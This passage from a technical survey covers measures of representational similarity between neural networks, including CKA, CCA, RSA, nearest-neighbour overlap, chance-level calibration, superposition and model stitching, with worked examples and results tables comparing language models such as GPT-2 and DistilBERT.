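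$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 400 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 40 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{40^2 + 4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\ \sqrt{400^2 + 4^2}} = \frac{1616}{5.66 \times 400.02} \approx 0.71$$

The other measures fall in between or lower:

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores stretching one column | Result for $X$ and $Y$ |
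|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the same components survive | 1 |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 (0 means identical) |
| RSA, Euclidean, Spearman | Yes | Yes | No | 0.87 |
| RSA, Euclidean, Pearson | Yes | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.71 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 1$ | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 on average |

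PWCCA gives 1 here because all the correlations are 1, whatever their weights. SVCCA also gives 1, but this is weaker evidence of similarity. The first column of $Y$ has 400/404 of the variance, just over 99 percent, so SVCCA drops the second column before the comparison. It would still give 1 if the second column contained noise of the same size. The nearest-neighbour score is an average because each row of $X$ has two equally close neighbours, only one of which stays close in $Y$.

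The effect on CKA grows with the number of columns. Suppose $X$ has $d$ uncorrelated columns of equal variance and $Y$ is the same except that one column is $s$ times as large. The same calculation gives:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s^2 + d - 1}{\sqrt{d}\ \sqrt{s^4 + d - 1}} \ \longrightarrow\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \quad \text{as } s \to \infty$$

With two columns, the limit for CKA is 0.71, and stretching by a factor of 10 nearly reaches it. With the 768 columns of GPT-2, the limit is about 0.04. In that case, a factor of 3 lowers CKA only to 0.96, but a factor of 10 lowers it to 0.30 and a factor of 100 to 0.04. CCA stays at 1 throughout, provided there are enough inputs. The Procrustes measure is less sensitive than CKA because CKA depends on the square of the stretch. The cosine between the two matrices after the best rotation is still 0.95 at a factor of 10, and falls to 0.30 only at a factor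 of 100.

Copying a column has the same effect on the dot products as scaling it up, so replacing one column with a hundred identical copies is equivalent to multiplying it by 10. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated and redundant features, along with unequal scaling, among the changes that can lower linear CKA even when two networks match in a precise mathematical sense.

CKA can also overstate similarity. Suppose two representations with 768 columns share a single column that is 10 times as large as the rest, and the remaining 767 columns of one are unrelated to those of the other. The shared column has less than 12 percent of the variance, but CKA is $10^4/(10^4+767)$, or 0.93. The average CCA correlation would be about 0.001. Two models can therefore have a high CKA when they share little besides one dominant direction, and a low CKA when they contain the same information but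 differ in how much variance each part of it has.

### Choosing positions, tokens and layers

All these measures take one row per input, but a transformer computes a vector for every token at every layer. The researcher has to choose which vectors to use, which is harder when the models have different attention masks.

In an autoregressive model, only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, so many researchers use the vector at that position. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models this way, with CKA as the main measure and SVCCA and mutual nearest neighbours as checks. BERT-type models put a special token called CLS at the start of each text, and classifiers built on these models usually use that token's vector. A third option is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all tokens. Wu and Khosla used mean pooling, excluding special tokens, for 16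 models that included both BERT-type models and GPT-2.

Mean pooling may not be neutral between the two kinds of model. Because of the causal mask, an autoregressive model's average includes activations computed from only part of the text, while a bidirectional model's are all computed from the whole text. Some of the difference between the two averages could come from the mask alone. To compare how two models carry out a task, it makes more sense to use the positions where they compute the answer, which are the last token in GPT-2 and the masked position in DistilBERT.

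Different tokenizers cause a related problem, because the ninth token of one model may not match the ninth of the other. Using a single vector per text avoids this. To compare individual words, a researcher can average the vectors of each word's tokens, or use the vector of its last token, which is the first position where an autoregressive model has received the whole word. Klabunde and colleagues chose not to use every token as a row, partly because long texts would then influence the score more than short ones. The running time of many measures also grows with the square of the number of rows.

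The researcher also has to pair up layers, and GPT-2 and DistilBERT offer 72 possible pairs. There are several ways to deal with them:

- **Compare every pair and report the whole grid.** Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, did this with CKA for Pythia models of different sizes. Early layers were similar across sizes. In the middle layers, the 2.8-billion-parameter model differed from every other model with at least a billion parameters, which a single average could have hidden.
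- **Average all the pairs.** *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes this option. It gives a single number, but the average also covers pairs such as an early layer with a late one. Even a model compared with itself would usually score below 1.
- **Match layers by relative depth.** Layer 6 of GPT-2 goes with layer 3 of DistilBERT, since both are halfway through. This assumes that the two models do the same work at the same relative depth.
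- **Take the best-matching pair.** This allows for different depths, but the highest of 72 scores will tend to be high partly by luck.

Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much picking the best layer inflates a model's score. They compared deep speech models with simple acoustic features, which have only one "layer". Choosing each model's best layer accounted for 46 percent of the speech models' apparent advantage. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also treats layer selection as something to correct for before comparing scores.

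Comparing models at a single layer can also miss differences between them. Brown and colleagues examined copies of BERT that performed almost equally well on MNLI but differed in how well they handled sentences designed to mislead them. CKA separated the more successful copies from the less successful ones only in the later layers.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde and colleagues built the ReSi benchmark to test which similarity measures detect real differences between representations. It applies 24 measures to 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Its six tests use representations for which the researchers have independent reasons to consider some pairs more similar than others.

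Two tests use models that differ mainly in their random seeds. A good measure should give lower similarity to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy or more different predictions. Three more tests use groups of models trained on different data, some with random labels, some with a planted clue that revealed the label, and some with heavily altered text. A good measure should give higher similarity to models in the same group than to models in different groups. The last test checks whether the measure gives higher similarity to nearby layers of one model than to distant layers.

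The language models were BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, an autoregressive model with 1.7 billion parameters. Klabunde and colleagues trained them further to classify film reviews or sentence pairs. The results for BERT on film reviews, with the CLS token, show how uneven the measures are:

| Measure | Accuracy gap | Different predictions | Random labels | Planted clue | Altered text | Layer order |
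|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect. Scores on the three middle tests show how cleanly a measure separates the groups, and the other scores are rank correlations. PWCCA puts BERT's layers in perfect order but is the worst measure in the table at recognising models trained on random labels. The nearest-neighbour measure is best at detecting the planted clue and second worst on random labels.

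No similarity measure was best across all the tests. Linear CKA ranked first overall on the language tests, but eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a closely related measure.

Small choices in preparing the data also changed the scores. Skipping the step that scales both matrices to the same size improved the Procrustes distance's score from 0.49 to 0.86 on random labels but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.43 on altered text. Switching from the CLS token to mean pooling lowered CKA's score on random labels from 0.84 to 0.43 for ALBERT on sentence pairs. For BERT on the same data, the switch raised PWCCA's score on the planted clue from 0.56 to 0.83.

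The best measure can also change with the kind of model. On film reviews with a planted clue, the nearest-neighbour measure scored 0.64 for BERT and CKA scored 0.38, but for SmolLM2 CKA scored higher, at 0.87 to 0.74. This makes the ranking hard to apply to pairs of models with different architectures, which ReSi never compares. All its tests except layer order also use only the last layer. CKA's first place is a reason to include it in a comparison of GPT-2 and DistilBERT, but not to rely on it alone.

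### When measures disagree

Wu and colleagues tested whether similarity measures can distinguish families of models, using 35 image models trained on the same dataset but with different architectures and training methods. For each measure, they calculated how many standard deviations the average score within families was above the average between families. RSA reached 3.95 and CKA 3.91, while linear predictivity separated the families less well. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also found that measures with stricter constraints separated families better. A flexible map can compensate for many of the differences between families.

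Separating model families is a questionable standard here, though. It favors measures that give low scores to models with different designs, but a comparison of autoregressive and bidirectional models is supposed to find out whether such models are similar. *Measuring the Measures* acknowledges that models from different families may sometimes really converge.

Papers also differ on how well CKA works. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a neighbour-based measure instead, because earlier studies found that CKA gave very weak signals in high-dimensional representations. The measure finds each input's nearest neighbour in one model and checks how near that neighbour ranks to the same input in the other model. ReSi's results favour CKA for language, but its tests concern classification and mostly the last layer, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

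Part of the explanation is that two models can agree on the overall arrangement of inputs but disagree on how nearby inputs are arranged. Wu and Khosla measured this with a version of RSA that can restrict the comparison to inputs that are close together in at least one of the models. They ran a simulation with 20 points in five clusters. When they kept the clusters in place and shuffled the points inside them, ordinary RSA was 0.93 and the local score was −0.16. When they rearranged the clusters but kept the layout inside each one, ordinary RSA was 0.14 and the local score was 1.00.

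Their 16 language models were more like the second case. On ordinary web text, the average RSA between models was about 0.53. It was about 0.10 for the closest neighbours (about 0.5 percent of the texts) and 0.31 when the neighbourhood covered 20 percent. Two language models could therefore look fairly similar under CKA or ordinary RSA but dissimilar under a nearest-neighbour measure, and both results could be right.

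The choice of inputs may matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski studied this with vowels, whose acoustic arrangement researchers can measure independently of any model. They used RSA, CKA and the Procrustes distance to rank 27 representations of speech by how well they matched this arrangement. The three rankings correlated at 0.94 or above, but at only 0.78 to 0.91 among the 16 representations left after removing controls such as untrained networks. Changing the vowels had a larger effect. Trained models had an advantage of about 0.05 over simple acoustic features, but this advantage differed by 0.15 on average between two random selections of five English vowel categories.

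Wu and Khosla found that similarity scores between language models also depend on the inputs. Average RSA was 0.48 across a varied set of sentences but 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical structure and different words. For word lists, it was 0.38 with real words and 0.31 with made-up ones. Number-sequence prompts resemble the sentences with a shared structure, since they repeat one template with different fillers. Two models might therefore score lower on number sequences than on ordinary text, even if their methods differed no more on this task than on others.

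## Chance levels, ceilings and distortions in similarity scores

Two models with a CKA of 0.6 on 500 prompts may be no more similar than unrelated ones, because two tables of random numbers with 500 rows and 768 columns each would score about the same. To interpret a score, a researcher needs to know the chance level, which is the score of unrelated representations, and the ceiling, which is the score of the most similar pair one could fairly expect. Some common properties of neural networks can also lower the score of models that contain the same information.

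### Why unrelated representations score above zero

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić calculated what happens when two representations have nothing to do with each other. Let $C$ be the table of covariances between the columns of $X$ and the columns of $Y$. If all the columns are independent and have a variance of 1, every true covariance is zero. With a limited number of inputs $n$, however, each estimate is slightly off. CKA squares the estimates, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out:

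$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

Here $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the numbers of columns. For GPT-2 and DistilBERT, the sum has nearly 590,000 terms. CKA then divides it by the corresponding sums within each model. For Gaussian data with $d$ columns in both models, this gives roughly:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d(n+d)/(n-1)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

When both models have 768 columns, the chance level is 0.61 for 500 inputs, 0.43 for 1,000 and 0.07 for 10,000. When the models differ in width, the chance level is the geometric mean of the values for each width. Replacing one model with one as wide as Qwen2.5 7B (3,584 columns) raises the chance level for 500 inputs from 0.61 to 0.73. A researcher who tested small and large models on the same prompts would therefore find the large ones more similar even if all of them were unrelated.

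The inflation also affects models that have something in common. Suppose two models' true CKA, the value they would get with unlimited inputs, is 0.25. With 500 inputs and 768 columns, the measured value would be about 0.70. Gröger and colleagues prove that the measured value approaches 1 as the models get wider, whatever the true value.

Other measures have very different chance levels:

| Measure | Score of unrelated representations |
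|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rises with width, roughly as $d/(n+d)$ |
| Procrustes, as a similarity | Rises with width |
| PWCCA | Close to 1 once there are as many columns as inputs |
| SVCCA | Hardly changes with width |
| RSA, Spearman | Close to 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width |

With 10 neighbours and 500 inputs, the chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is 0.02, so a score of 0.2 is ten times the chance level. A CKA of 0.6 on the same prompts, however, could be due to chance alone.

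### Biased and unbiased CKA

CKA compares two tables of dot products, and most of its inflation comes from their diagonals. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which in a model with many columns tends to be much larger than the dot products between different inputs. Two tables with large diagonal entries therefore look similar to CKA even if their other entries are unrelated.

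The standard formula is known as biased CKA. Unbiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables after this step, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, it is:

$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(KL) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top KL\,\mathbf{1}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}_u = \frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}$$

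The first term in the brackets multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the other two correct for the tables' averages. Unrelated representations score about zero, sometimes slightly below.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns, and found that biased CKA depended heavily on the number of columns. Its chance level, by the calculation above, is 0.07 for the narrowest table and 0.71 for the widest. Biased CKA can also rise as similarity disappears. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to the activations or shuffling them so that the inputs no longer matched raised biased CKA but not unbiased CKA.

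*Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2025) contains an extreme case. The researchers built new networks piece by piece, training each piece to match the activations of an existing network. When they began building a GPT-2 Small to match GPT-2 Large, the new blocks still had random weights, but their biased CKA with GPT-2 Large's trained blocks was 0.98. Each batch contained 256 texts, and each row held the activations of all 128 tokens in a text, giving nearly 100,000 columns. Independent Gaussian data of that shape would score above 0.99.

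The score was already 0.98, so training the blocks to increase it achieved little. Subramaniam and colleagues plotted the dot products, found that the diagonals dominated, and switched to unbiased CKA. GPT-2 Small trained with unbiased CKA had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 24.98, compared with 28.01 without matching. So unbiased CKA gave the training something to improve. This doesn't prove that it measured what GPT-2 Large had learned, because matching an untrained GPT-2 Large worked almost as well, with a perplexity of 25.10.

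### The best of many layer pairs

Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers also inflates similarity scores, and unbiased CKA doesn't correct for this. The best score tends to rise with the number of pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of the 72 pairs of layers in GPT-2 and DistilBERT would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. For two models with 48 layers each, it would be about 3.5 above. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but deeper models still have an advantage.

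Gröger and colleagues tested this with simulated models with 2 to 128 layers of random numbers. The highest CKA between any two layers rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair's score separately and then taking the highest did not fix this. The correction has to apply to the reported score, which here is the maximum.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both kinds of inflation by measuring the chance level directly:

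1. Compute the score for the two representations as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each prompt in one model goes with a random prompt in the other. The shuffle leaves the width and the variances unchanged.
3. Compute the score again. Repeat with new shuffles, at least 200 times in all.
4. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and find the value 95 percent of the way up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores. It becomes the threshold $\tau$.
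5. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the measured score was 0.70 and the threshold would be about 0.61. The calibrated score is then (0.70 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 0.23, close to the true value. To calibrate the highest score among many layer pairs, the researcher applies each shuffle identically to every layer of the second model, recomputes the whole grid and records its highest score. The threshold comes from these maxima.

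The method works for any similarity measure and makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed, but it does assume that the inputs are interchangeable. Number-sequence prompts often come from a few templates, and two models could score higher than they would under a full shuffle just because both separate the templates. To find out whether the models agree on anything else, the researcher can shuffle only among prompts with the same template.

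### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Calibration changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world. Huh et al. had found that better language models were more similar to vision models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 images and their captions. They compared up to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using the best pair of layers each time. They then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the ability of the language model:

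| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, biased | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA, unbiased | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global measures lost most or all of the trend, but the neighbourhood measures kept it. All 204 model pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, under which models increasingly place the same inputs near each other. The exact distances between those inputs don't seem to match, since a version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between very close inputs gave scores no higher than chance for most model pairs.

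Later work disputes both parts of this result. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. The threshold depends largely on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best, so the correction can be too strict.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the link between neighbour overlap and language ability weakened as the collection of images and captions grew from 1,024 towards a million. The overlap was only about 1 percent, which shows little agreement even though it is well above the chance level of 0.001 percent for 10 neighbours among a million. *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that at least part of the drop occurs because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the collection grows.

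Differences between global and local similarity scores are also hard to interpret because, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out, the measures differ both in scale and in what they compare. CKA, a global measure, uses the sizes of dot products, while neighbour overlap, a local one, uses only the order of distances. Two language models could score high on one measure and low on the other because of either difference.

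### Very large activations

Scores can also be too low, because a single column with much larger values than the others can cut CKA sharply, and language models have such columns. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes outlier features, dimensions with large values at most tokens, from massive activations, enormous values at very few tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found activation outliers mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These outliers appeared in early layers, persisted through the middle layers and faded towards the end.

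The size of the largest activations varies greatly between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), they were around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and also large in GPT-2 models, but stayed below about 40 in Llama 3 8B. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance there, so CKA between two such models mostly compares those few directions.

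Concentrated variance also lowers the chance level. When the columns have unequal variances, the formula for the chance level uses an effective number of dimensions $D$ in place of $d$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{D}{n+D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components. $D$ is 768 if all 768 variances are equal, and it is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. Trained and untrained versions of a model can therefore have very different chance levels.

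This probably explains a strange result in Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. The study compared the middle layers of Qwen2 0.5B, an autoregressive model, with those of the encoder of Google's FLAN-T5, which is bidirectional:

| Models | Mutual nearest neighbours | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.18–0.30 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.013–0.015 |
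| Untrained | 0.05–0.06 | 0.95 | 0.81–0.82 |

CKA was much lower for the trained models than for the untrained ones, but this may not mean that training destroyed nearly all the similarity between the two models. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low scores to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. The small number of inputs probably matters too: the study used 24 pairs of concepts, so at most 48 inputs. Independent data with 48 rows and 768 columns would score 0.94, so the untrained models' high CKA may be pure chance. If one direction dominates each trained model, the chance level is only 1/49, or 0.02, which is about what the trained pair scored. In that case, CKA measures almost nothing about the hundreds of other dimensions, where the nearest-neighbour scores suggest that the models have something in common.

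Whether the study appears to show a clear effect of bidirectional attention also depends on the measure. CKA ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 among three autoregressive models and was 0.11 or less between each of them and FLAN-T5. But the nearest-neighbour scores overlapped, at 0.19 to 0.43 among the autoregressive models and 0.10 to 0.40 with FLAN-T5.

Researchers can limit the influence of large activations in several ways. Cárdenas Piepereit left out the first token of the autoregressive models, because including it made the averages for almost any two words look identical. Other options are to divide each column by its standard deviation or to use a rank-based measure. Deleting the large dimensions is riskier, since the model may use them. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer help models predict frequent words. Comparing similarity scores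 with and without such dimensions would show how much the scores depend on them.

### Superposition

Superposition can lower scores even without any unusually large values. A network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this is a numeral") than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. The features remain recoverable as long as few are active at once. But two models can spread the same features over their neurons in different combinations.

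Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how superposition lowers scores on measures that match individual neurons. If each neuron in one model carries a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes $r$ features equally, the best matches have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{r}$. With three features per neuron, the correlation is 0.58, even though the two models represent exactly the same features.

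Longon and colleagues also trained pairs of toy networks, identical except for their random seeds, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair combined their shared features differently. The researchers then applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a longer list of features with only a few active at a time. With 16 or 32 neurons, matching these recovered features gave much higher similarity scores than matching neurons. With 8 neurons it gave lower scores, possibly because the two networks had stored different features.

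The results for full-size vision networks were less consistent. Sparse autoencoders raised the matching scores in the deep layers of both architectures but lowered them in a middle layer of one. Similarity scores from linear regression mostly fell when Longon and colleagues used recovered features for both networks. They attribute the drop to errors that the autoencoders introduce.

CKA ignores rotation, so it might seem immune to how features are arranged. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that it isn't. When there are more features than neurons, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so unrelated features interfere with each other in the dot products that CKA compares. If two models have $m$ neurons each and arrange the same $F$ features independently at random, their CKA is roughly:

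$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{m}{m+F}$$

With 768 neurons and ten times as many features, the score would be about 0.09. The formula assumes unlimited inputs, so adding more would not raise the score. In simulations, pairs of models that shared only some features sometimes scored higher than pairs with identical features packed into fewer neurons.

Random, independent arrangements of features are a worst case. Models trained on similar text may well arrange their features similarly, and Liu and colleagues note that their formula would not apply to such models. They also tested pairs of vision models, DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, sparse features from one model predicted the second model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they had trained the autoencoders that produced these features partly to predict activations across models, which may explain some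 of the advantage.

### The ceiling: a second training run

Because of these distortions, even two training runs of the same model will usually score below 1, and their score is the ceiling for comparisons between models. A difference between GPT-2 and BERT is evidence of an effect of attention or training objective only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of GPT-2 or two runs of BERT.

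Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this baseline for five pairs of standard BERT models trained from different seeds. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of both. Under PWCCA, changing the seed could change a representation more than moving many layers up or down within one model. CKA was better at matching corresponding layers. Under CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to its own layers 4 and 10. But Ding and colleagues could delete almost all the principal components of a representation before its CKA distance from the original exceeded the distance between two seeds. Two models can therefore reach the CKA ceiling even if they match only in their strongest principal components.

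Some high published figures can't serve as ceilings for comparisons between models. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports correlations above 0.99 between models trained from three seeds, but it computes CKA between layers within each model and then correlates the resulting grids. The high correlations show that the same layers resemble each other in every model, but layer 5 of one model could still differ from layer 5 of another.

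The ceiling also depends on how the models were trained. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small autoregressive transformers on artificial grammars with 30 seeds. CKA between the runs was higher when the models first learned part of the grammar on its own. A ceiling measured under one training procedure may therefore be too high or too low for models trained another way.

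*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses a design that could separate the effect of the objective from that of the seed. It trained 10 GPT-type models on each of three objectives, with the same architecture and text, and used RSA to compare all 45 pairs within each objective. It compared models across objectives only by how well they matched different parts of the brain. If one objective were next-token prediction and another were filling in blanks, the gap between RSA scores within and across objectives would show how much the objective matters.

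Once the chance level and the ceiling are known, a score can be placed between them:

$$\text{relative similarity} = \frac{s - \text{chance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{chance}}$$

A CKA of 0.70 is only 26 percent of the way from the chance level to the ceiling if those are 0.61 and 0.95, but 93 percent of the way if they are 0.07 and 0.75.

GPT-2 and DistilBERT were trained independently, so a teacher-student pair would not be a fair ceiling for their similarity score. Better ceilings would come from comparing GPT-2 with a second GPT-2, and DistilBERT with a second DistilBERT whose teacher was a separately trained BERT.

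## Comparing models by swapping or matching their working parts

Even with a known chance level and ceiling, a score such as CKA measures only how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. The models could share properties that neither uses for the task, or differ in properties that don't affect either model's answer. A more direct test of functional similarity is to insert activations from one model into the other and check whether the second model still works. Other methods match the models' circuits or features without inserting activations from one into the other.

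### Model stitching

Stitching joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it for image networks in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned it into a general way of comparing models. It has four steps:

1. Take two trained models, A and B, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep B's layers up to layer $m$ and A's layers after layer $\ell$.
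3. Connect them with a small map $s$, usually one matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. In a transformer, the same map applies to every token's vector.
4. Train only the map, then compare the combined model's error with A's.

The difference in error is the stitching penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}\left(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le m}\right) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

The map has to be simple, because a powerful map could learn to do the task on its own, and the result would then depend little on B. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching an untrained network to a trained one, and found that the penalty was high, especially at late layers.

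Stitching raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points for image networks that differed only in their random seeds, and by at most about 5 points when one network was trained with labels and the other without. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks of the same architecture learn similar representations, even from different objectives. CKA scores did not show this similarity consistently. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 for the pairs with different objectives, and were sometimes close to 0 for pairs with different seeds.

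The two methods can disagree because CKA counts every column of a representation, whether or not the model uses it. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to one model's activations lowers CKA, but a stitching map can give those columns zero weight. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, limits the error after stitching. Stitching is therefore more likely to work when alignment is high, though it can still work when alignment is low.

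Stitching results also depend on direction. Early layers from a network trained on more data improved a weaker network, making the stitching penalty negative, but the reverse swap may not work. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires a good map in each direction before counting two representations as functionally similar.

The early stitching studies all used image models, as *NinaXander* (2026) points out. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied the method to autoregressive language models of different sizes from the same family. They trained each map to reproduce the second model's activations, and measured the average loss on web text:

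| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller model's early layers, larger model's late layers | Larger model's early layers, smaller model's late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 Medium with GPT-2 Small's early layers did almost exactly as well as GPT-2 Small alone. Its late layers could use the smaller model's activations but couldn't make up for what those activations lacked. The Gemma pair was less compatible. The combined model had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for Gemma 2 9B, so it typically gave the right token about 40% as much probability. These are favourable cases, since the models in each pair had the same design and similar training data, and Chen and colleagues stitched at the pair of layers with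 the highest SVCCA.

### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

A good result after stitching doesn't guarantee that the two models represent inputs similarly. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared two ways of training the map. Task-loss matching, which Bansal and colleagues used, rewards correct answers. Direct matching rewards activations close to those that the second model would have computed itself:

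$$\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_x \left\| s\left(B_{\le m}(x)\right) - A_{\le \ell}(x) \right\|$$

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNets (a standard image network, here with 8 blocks) and ten small vision transformers with 12 blocks. They then checked two basic requirements. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks that differ only in their seeds, it should be the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each method met these requirements:

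| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. This happened even though training started from the direct match. For a layer stitched to itself, the direct match is a map that changes nothing, which is a perfect solution, but training moved away from it.

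To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish a network's natural activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors could separate the stitched activations from the natural ones, often perfectly. The map had produced activations that the second network never computes but that still lead it to the right answer. Direct matching mostly avoided this. When it indicated high similarity, the stitched activations also looked natural. Failure under task-loss matching is still good evidence that the models are incompatible, because the map couldn't produce the right answers even when unnatural activations were allowed.

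In a more extreme example, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025, *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*) successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image networks. If each cluster stands for one class, the stitching map only has to send each cluster to some point that the late layers classify correctly.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tested two fixes. The first, functional latent alignment, trains the map so that every layer after the stitch, up to the second-to-last, produces nearly the same output as it would in the intact second model. This is stricter than matching only the final answers. Compared with direct matching, it is more tolerant of differences that later layers ignore.

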